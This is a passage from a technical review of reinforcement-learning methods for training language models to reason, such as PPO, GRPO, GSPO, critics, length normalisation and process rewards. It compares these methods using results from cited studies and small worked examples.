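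"Sharpening" can also mean making a model's most probable responses even more probable, without any reward. Zhang and colleagues tested this with power sampling, a method meant to draw responses in proportion to the fourth power of their base probability. It raised three base models' scores on MATH-500 by 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points. On AIME 2024 and 2025, however, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 9.6% and 13.8% with power sampling, while the trained model scored 23.1% and 22.9%. The sampler was approximate and nearly doubled the share of responses without a final answer, so the test does not rule out exact sharpening.

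The next experiment combined the base and trained models. The base model wrote the response, but the trained model chose the next token wherever their preferences differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. In a larger run, the combination solved 67.5% of problems within 256 attempts, significantly more than the trained model alone, but its lead over the base model was not statistically significant. The trained model's choices are therefore more useful than its own pass@256 suggests, but the experiment does not show that they lead to solutions the base model could never reach.

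When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on mathematics, pass@1 most often rose while pass@1024 fell, especially on mathematical benchmarks. But on BoxNet, a task the Qwen model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change in Qwen's pass@1024 on CodeContests, a programming benchmark.

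They also sorted the Qwen models' solutions to 240 questions by their main strategy. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses followed a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. This is weak evidence of new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has about a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses.

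In their theory, pass@k can rise or fall without any new strategies because training on some prompts changes how often the policy chooses each strategy on related ones. If training raises the chance of solving a problem on a single attempt from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to almost 100%. If training suppresses the only strategy that works, the trained model no longer solves the problem within 1,024 attempts.

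When k is large, guessing can also raise the score. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing solves 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. Cheng and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2026), who show that checking the reasoning as well as the final answer can change which model appears able to solve more problems.

The softmax gives every response some probability, so the base model can in principle produce any response. The practical question is whether training can make a response common enough to appear in a realistic number of samples. The barrier that Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu proved is a worst case, and training on related tasks can avoid it, because success on easier prompts can raise the probability of correct answers to harder ones. Huang and colleagues cite theoretical work in which training on a mixture of difficulties makes this possible. Liu and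 colleagues (2025), who developed ProRL, reported that prolonged training widened the range of problems their model could solve. Their method included reference resets, which is consistent with the theory of coverage collapse but does not show that the resets caused the improvement.

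## Assigning credit to tokens in practice

A training program receives one score for a response but must pick a weight for every token's gradient. The widely used algorithms combine the two formal models to do this. They take one score for the whole answer, as in a bandit, and apply weights, ratios and limits to each token, as in a decision process.

### PPO and its critic

PPO samples a batch of responses, keeps a copy of the policy that wrote them as π_old, and takes several gradient steps on the same batch. For the token y_t after prefix s_t it computes the ratio

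ρ_t = π_θ(y_t | s_t)/π_old(y_t | s_t)

and maximises the average over tokens of

min( ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t )

A_t is an estimate of the token's advantage, and clip moves a ratio outside the range to the nearest limit. A common value of ε is 0.2. Lambert shows case by case that the minimum removes a token's gradient only when the policy has already moved far enough in the desired direction, which means a ratio above 1 + ε for a token with a positive advantage or below 1 − ε for one with a negative advantage. On the first step all the ratios are 1, so PPO takes an ordinary policy-gradient step.

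The advantages come from a critic, a second network that predicts the value V(s_t) of each prefix. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) turns these predictions into advantages. Without a discount, its formula is

A_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + …, where δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

The token reward r_t is 0 except at the last token, and the value of a finished response is 0. When λ is 1, the intermediate values cancel and A_t = r(x, y) − V(s_t). When λ is 0, A_t includes only the change in value at the current token.

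In the two-token toy problem, an exact critic with λ = 0 gives the tokens of the wrong response bb their true advantages, +0.25 and −0.5. With λ = 1, PPO is REINFORCE with a separate baseline for each prefix. The first token's advantage estimate is then the score of 0 minus the prompt's value of 0.25, or −0.25, so PPO still penalizes the correct first token for the mistake in the second.

The advantage of λ = 1 is that an inaccurate critic cannot bias the average update, because a baseline that depends only on the prefix adds no bias. Suppose the critic wrongly valued the prefix a at 0.3 and b at 0.2. With λ = 0, the average gradient for the log-odds of starting with b would be −0.025 instead of 0.125, and training would make the correct opening less likely. With λ = 1, the average stays at 0.125 and only the noise changes. Compared with λ = 1, intermediate values reduce the noise but add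 some bias.

### GRPO: one advantage for the whole response

GRPO has no critic. It samples G responses to the same prompt and computes

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token of response i then gets the advantage A_i. Leaving out the KL penalty, the objective is

(1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t min( ρ_{i,t} A_i, clip(ρ_{i,t}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i )

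where |y_i| is the number of tokens in the response. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If four are correct, the advantages are +1 and −1.

Subtracting the group mean is nearly the same as using the leave-one-out baseline. The mean includes the response's own reward, which scales the average update by (G − 1)/G. Lambert shows that multiplying the mean-subtracted reward by G/(G − 1) gives exactly the leave-one-out advantage, if the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

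Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective. With a 0/1 reward, a large group and success probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the prompt contributes ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2 arcsin(√p). GRPO without length division therefore maximises the average of that function over prompts, whereas REINFORCE maximises average accuracy. A prompt that the model solves 1% or 99% of the time gets about five times as much weight as one it solves half the time. Dr. GRPO drops the division, but Lambert points out that prompts where only one sample finds the answer may be the ones most worth learning from.

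### Reusing samples: token ratios and sequence ratios

After the first gradient step, the policy being trained is no longer the one that generated the batch. The exact correction weights each response by π_θ(y | x)/π_old(y | x), which is the product of all its token ratios. Over a thousand tokens, this product becomes unusable. If each token is 1% more likely under the new policy than under the old one, the response's weight is about 21,000.

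PPO and GRPO instead weight each token by its own ratio and ignore how the probability of the surrounding text has changed. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives every token of a response the same weight, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

s(θ) = ( π_θ(y | x)/π_old(y | x) )^(1/|y|)

Suppose the toy policy's probability of a after b has risen from 0.5 to 0.605, while its probabilities for the first token have stayed the same. The algorithms weight the two tokens of ba as follows.

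| Correction | Weight on b | Weight on a |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| PPO and GRPO | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| GSPO | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Neither practical method is exact, but GSPO is appealing because it is stable. Token ratios fluctuate widely in long responses and in mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through only some of their parameters, and one extreme ratio can dominate an update.

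The two kinds of ratio also lead to different clipping. With ε = 0.2, PPO would drop the gradient of the second token above and keep that of the first, while GSPO keeps or drops the whole response. GSPO's ratio is an average over tokens, so it varies less than the individual token ratios and needs a much narrower clipping range. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) allows ratios only between 0.998 and 1.0025.

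Rare tokens soon reach the token-level limit, so training may repeatedly drop a token that begins a key reasoning step. The CISPO method keeps every token in the update by limiting the ratio itself and using it as a fixed weight on each token's gradient of log π.

### What dividing by length does

GRPO averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses, which introduces a factor of 1/|y|, where |y| is the response length. GSPO gets the same factor from differentiating the geometric mean of the token probability ratios. With the group baseline b held fixed, dividing by length makes training maximise (r − b)/|y| instead of r.

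With b = 0.5, a correct answer contributes 0.005 to the objective if it has 100 tokens and 0.0005 if it has 1,000. A wrong answer contributes −0.005 and −0.0005 at the same lengths. The objective therefore favours short correct answers and long wrong ones. If correctness does not depend on length, r − b averages zero at every length, so these two effects cancel on average and produce no net drift in length.

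Liu and colleagues argue that GSPO's clipping makes responses shorter. Developers often set the upper limit on the probability ratio further from 1 than the lower limit, which leaves more room to raise probabilities than to lower them. Clipping then removes more wrong responses than correct ones from the update, so the pull towards short correct answers dominates. Their remedy, LUSPO, multiplies each response's term by its length. On the first step this restores the REINFORCE gradient for each response, apart from the division by the standard deviation of the rewards.

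The researchers compared GSPO and LUSPO on three models. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a mixture-of-experts model, scored 76.7% on AIME 2024 after GSPO and 83.6% after LUSPO. On AIME 2025 it scored 59.2% and 76.3%. Qwen2.5-7B-Base averaged 37.3% over four mathematics benchmarks after GSPO and 41.3% after LUSPO. Responses were 1.5 to 1.6 times as long after LUSPO as after GSPO. These text-only tests did not include GRPO, but a test with a vision-language model did. In that test, GRPO averaged 44.0%, GSPO 43.6% and LUSPO 45.6%.

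Samineni and colleagues instead attribute growing responses to the way GRPO spreads one advantage evenly over all tokens and scales it by length. They dispute the popular view that this growth is evidence of a model learning to reason. On Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target, GRPO training made Qwen2.5-1.5B's wrong answers much longer after an initial dip, while its correct answers grew only slightly. Training on correct responses alone did not have this effect.

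Giving every token equal credit cannot by itself cause the length effect, because REINFORCE does the same and does not favor any particular length. Dividing by length could cause it, but the comparison varies whether failed responses enter the update and does not vary the division. There were also fewer wrong answers as training went on, so the remaining ones may have come from harder puzzles that lead to longer attempts.

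Liu and colleagues' results show how much other choices affect whether responses grow or shrink. When only the loss function changed, the vision-language model's responses grew under GRPO and shrank under GSPO, although both divide by response length. Adding a harder mathematics dataset made responses grow under GSPO too.

### Which choices follow the true gradient

On freshly sampled responses, some of these devices leave the average update pointing along the gradient of expected reward, and others change it.

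| Choice | Effect on the average update |
|---|---|
| Baseline that depends only on the prompt or prefix | None |
| Group mean as baseline | Shrinks it by (G − 1)/G |
| Critic with λ below 1 | Biases it when the critic is wrong |
| Dividing by the group's standard deviation | Gives more weight to very easy and very hard prompts |
| Dividing by response length | Replaces the reward r with (r − b)/\|y\| |
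| Clipping | None on the first step, then removes some terms |

When the program reuses samples, the token ratio and the geometric mean are both approximations. They are close as long as the policy stays near π_old, and clipping is meant to keep it there.

### A critic that sees only the prompt

PPO's learned critic has to estimate the value of thousands of prefixes in a long solution, and its estimates are often poor. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, plotted a critic's predictions along solutions to mathematics problems and found that those for correct and incorrect solutions separated only near the end. Earlier in the response, the predictions barely changed after wrong steps. In correct solutions, the advantages of the last tokens vanish after the predictions separate. This is not an error in itself, because the remaining tokens don't affect the outcome of a response that is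 already certain to succeed.

Their algorithm, Sequence-Level PPO, treats the response as one action. Its critic predicts a single number V(x), the probability that the current policy will solve the prompt, and every token gets the advantage

A = r(x, y) − V(x)

The algorithm needs one response per prompt where GRPO needs a group. Despite the name, it still computes and clips ratios token by token.

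The researchers trained two models that already wrote long solutions, and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks with 16 samples per problem.

| Method | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 52.5% |
| PPO with a critic for every prefix | 44.1% | 56.4% |
| GRPO, eight responses per prompt | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| Sequence-Level PPO | 48.1% | 58.1% |

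Sequence-Level PPO reached GRPO's best score 5.9 times as fast. Replacing the larger model's critic with one of 1.5 billion parameters raised the average score to 58.6% and cut memory use by 12.8%. Judging whether a problem is solvable seems to take a much smaller network than solving it. The leads over GRPO are only about one percentage point, and two of the five benchmarks have 30 problems each.

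Wang and colleagues credit the bandit formulation for the improvement over PPO. To test another explanation, they gave ordinary PPO's critic the same loss function, and PPO still failed. But their PPO runs used λ = 1, so both algorithms maximize the same expected reward, and the remaining difference is the baseline, which is V(s_t) in PPO and V(x) in the bandit version. An exact prefix critic would be the better baseline. In the toy problem, it reduces the average squared advantage of the second token from 0.1875 to 0.125. The experiment is therefore evidence that critics learn prefix values badly on long responses, rather than evidence against modelling generation as a decision process.

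### Measuring a prefix's value by restarting from it

A training program can also measure prefix values directly. VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al., 2024) returns to a prefix, samples several continuations from the current policy, and uses their average score as the prefix's value. The estimates have no systematic error because no network has to learn the values.

Differences between neighbouring estimates give unbiased advantages for individual steps, which a single score for the whole response cannot do. In the toy problem, fresh continuations of b succeed half the time, so the opening b gets an advantage of +0.25 on average, even within the failed response bb.

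Estimating the chance of success by sampling continuations takes extra computation. With eight continuations per step, a solution with 20 steps would need 160 extra continuations. Even then, an estimate near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.18, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.25. A step that raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore can't be reliably detected without data from many responses.

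Among later algorithms, VAPO (2025) kept a learned critic but trained it before the main run and adapted GAE to the length of the response, while Sequence-Level PPO dropped prefix values. Another line of work uses fresh continuations to train a separate reward model, which scores the steps of new responses without sampling more continuations.

### Advantages and Q-values as step rewards

A developer who trains such a model has to decide what it should predict. One option is the Q-function Q^μ, the chance of success after a step if some fixed policy μ finishes the response. Another is the advantage A^μ, the change in that chance. Jia and colleagues proved that the advantage is safe for any μ, as the discussion of reward shaping noted, and their proof rests on the performance difference lemma:

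J(π) − J(μ) = E_π[ Σ A^μ(s_t, a_t) ]

Here J is expected reward without a penalty. The total advantage that a policy π collects equals its improvement in J over μ. Since J(μ) is constant, the policy that collects the most advantage also has the highest expected reward. In the toy problem, the starting model has an expected reward of 0.25. A policy that always answers ba collects 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 in advantage, so its expected reward is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.

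Using Q-values instead of advantages as step rewards adds V^μ(s_t) to the reward for each step. A policy can then collect more reward by adding unnecessary steps when μ is likely to succeed. Suppose μ would finish correctly from some prefix 90% of the time, and a line of filler leaves that chance unchanged. The line has an advantage of 0 but a Q-value of 0.9, so ten such lines earn 9, more than finishing the answer could. Jia and colleagues constructed a problem in which maximising Q-values loses at least a third of the achievable reward. Many developers still train step reward models on Q-values.

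A step reward can be valid but uninformative. If μ almost never succeeds from an unfinished prefix, nearly all its advantages are zero until the last token, which receives the final score as before. Estimation errors also add up. The guarantee allows a loss of 2H√(Cε), where H is the number of steps, C measures how well the data cover all policies, and ε is the mean squared error of the fitted advantages. With ten steps, C = 4 and a typical error of 0.01, this loss is 0.4. C is usually far larger when states are prefixes.

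Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared process rewards with outcome rewards on GSM8K. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B using GRPO for 580 updates, with five responses per prompt. Their process reward was the share of a response's steps that matched calculations in the reference solution, with a penalty for overlong chains.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training, answering without written reasoning | 33.1% |
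| Final answer only | 53.8% |
| 10% process, 90% final answer | 49.3% |
| 50% process, 50% final answer | 57.4% |
| 90% process, 10% final answer | 61.1% |
| Process only | 63.7% |

The program averages the step marks into one number, and GRPO gives that number to every token, so this is still a bandit problem with a graded reward and doesn't test token-level credit. The gain may come from partial credit, which gives the responses in a group different rewards even when every final answer is wrong, and from the extra information in the reference solutions.

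Each figure comes from a single run, so the surprising result for the 10% mixture could be chance. On a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the reasoning traces from process-only training were valid, compared with 40% for the final-answer reward and 60% for the mixture with 90% process reward. These results suggest the opposite of the abstract's claim that process-only training produces more valid reasoning steps.

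### Is GRPO just filtered supervised learning?

Samineni and colleagues assume that each state is the prefix generated so far and that credit is split evenly across tokens. From these premises they infer that the setup is equivalent to a contextual bandit, and that GRPO reduces to filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning, which samples responses, sorts them with the verifier, and trains on the result.

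The derivation omits the KL penalty and assumes all ratios lie within the clipping range. Because A_i is the same for every token in a response, it can move outside the sum over tokens. With a 0/1 reward, A_i takes only two values per prompt, so the update raises the log-probability of correct responses with one weight and lowers that of wrong responses with another.

REINFORCE with a 0/1 reward resembles supervised learning on the learner's own successes whatever the states are, so this reduction does not depend on the premise about prefixes that yields the bandit equivalence. For example, a robot that receives a 0/1 score at the end of each task can learn by REINFORCE even in a world full of random events, and its update also raises the log-probability of the actions in successful attempts.

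Giving every token equal credit is a choice of algorithm, since PPO and VinePPO give different tokens different advantages in the same decision process. When all the reward comes at the end, the reward still to come from any point in the response is the final score. This answers another objection from Samineni and colleagues, that GRPO ignores the reward still to come. Using the same number for every token gives a noisy estimate of each token's own advantage, but the estimate is unbiased before the division by length.

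Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of given examples. The variant closest to GRPO draws new examples from the current policy throughout training and also lowers the probability of the failed ones. It gives correct responses a weight of +1 and wrong ones −1, which is 2(r − 0.5) when the reward r is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. This is REINFORCE with a constant baseline of one half, except that the variant skips groups in which all the responses are right or all are wrong.

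Its performance is close to GRPO's on GSM8K but less so on Countdown.

| Training of Qwen2.5 | GSM8K, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.9% | 78.2% | 37.7% | 71.4% |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 55.2% | 76.9% | 42.4% | 70.8% |
| Correct responses only | 51.7% | 75.0% | 44.0% | 53.6% |
| Wrong responses only | 55.3% | 76.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 55.7% | 76.4% | 37.9% | 65.9% |

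GSM8K scores are also close on larger models. Qwen3-8B reached 92.1% with GRPO, 91.8% with PPO and 91.5% with the variant that uses both kinds of response. These results support the narrower claim that, on such tasks, GRPO's exact weights matter little and even a learned critic adds little.

The runs trained only on wrong responses are the hardest to describe as supervised learning. On GSM8K they nearly matched GRPO without reinforcing any correct answers. Lowering the probability of sampled mistakes raises the probability of other responses, which helps if many of those are correct. On Countdown, where the untrained models almost never succeed, the same method failed completely.

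### How far raw success gets

Xie and colleagues started with a batched bandit that uses the raw reward and one response to each of 32 prompts, then measured separately what each refinement adds. In the starting version, failed responses affect the update only through a small KL penalty. To test GRPO's advantage estimate, they sampled eight responses per prompt but updated only on the first, using the other seven to compute its advantage. They then updated on all the responses and increased their number to 64.

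| Model and benchmark | Before training | Raw reward | GRPO advantage | 64 responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| OLMo-2-1B, GSM8K | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MATH | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| OLMo-2-1B, MATH | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

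Most of the improvement on GSM8K came with the raw reward, and the GRPO advantage added between 0 and 0.10. The starting scores were near zero, although Samineni and colleagues measured 35.8% for the same Llama model on GSM8K before training. This suggests that the models were not yet giving answers in the form the checker required. Much of the first improvement may therefore come from learning the format, and the later columns may be a better guide to reasoning.

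With eight responses per prompt, quadrupling the number of prompts per batch changed accuracy by between −0.02 and +0.05. When the total was fixed at 256 responses per round, eight responses to each of 32 prompts gave higher accuracy than one response to each of 256 prompts in all six cases, by 0.01 to 0.16. OLMo barely improved on MATH under any setting, and Xie and colleagues urge researchers to study why some pairs of model and dataset improve so little with training before refining the algorithms further.

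### What failed responses add

Sarangi and Sinha (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, ask when contrasting failures with successes beats training on successes alone. If a model trains to convergence on unlimited successful samples from a base policy π₀, and can represent any distribution, it ends at the success-conditioned policy

π⁺(y | x) = π₀(y | x) Q(x, y)/V(x)

where Q is the response's chance of success and V is the average chance under π₀. Suppose two responses are equally likely at first and succeed 90% and 30% of the time. Success-only training gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, which raises the average success rate from 0.6 to 0.75. The best policy would always choose the better response and reach 0.9.

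One method adds a term that pushes the log-probability of successful responses above that of failed ones by a margin δ. In a contextual bandit, a large enough margin and a large enough weight on the success-only term guarantee a result at least as good as success-only training, and strictly better if the responses that can succeed have unequal chances of success. Too small a margin can make the result worse. In one example, using the version that measures log-probabilities relative to the base policy, a margin below log(0.9/0.3), about 1.1, gives a worse result than success-only training.

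The contrast adds nothing when the verifier is deterministic. Success-only training already gives probability only to correct responses, which in the toy problem means always answering ba, and there is no ranking among correct responses left to improve.

The result depends on treating the whole response as the action. Individual tokens have unequal chances of success even under a perfect verifier, so a token-by-token contrast can use those differences. But the guarantee does not extend to decision processes in general, because the value of an early choice depends on how training changes the later ones. Sarangi and Sinha construct a process in which success-only training outperforms contrastive training at every margin and every finite weight on the success-only term.

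The main experiment used a search model that generates identifiers for 8.8 million passages. A second model graded relevance on a continuous scale, which meets the theorem's condition of unequal chances. The contrast raised the average reward from 0.647 to 0.684 for an early checkpoint of the search model, and from 0.695 to 0.723 for the final one.

Countdown does not meet this condition because its checker is deterministic. Even so, adding failures raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on Countdown from 53.6% to 65.9%. The theorem assumes exact optimisation, unlimited successes and a fixed base policy. A real run takes a limited number of noisy steps, and failures can help at each step by forming part of a baseline.

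How much they help depends on the weights. If gradients are about equally large for right and wrong responses, the noise is proportional to the average of (r − b)². This average is p for success-only training, p(1 − p) for the group mean, and 1/4 for equal weights of +1 and −1, after scaling their average update to match that of success-only training. Equal weights are therefore noisier than success-only training when the model succeeds less than a quarter of the time. Noise cannot fully explain why the smaller Qwen model did best on Countdown with successes alone, because GRPO, which uses the group mean, scored no higher there than equal weighting did.
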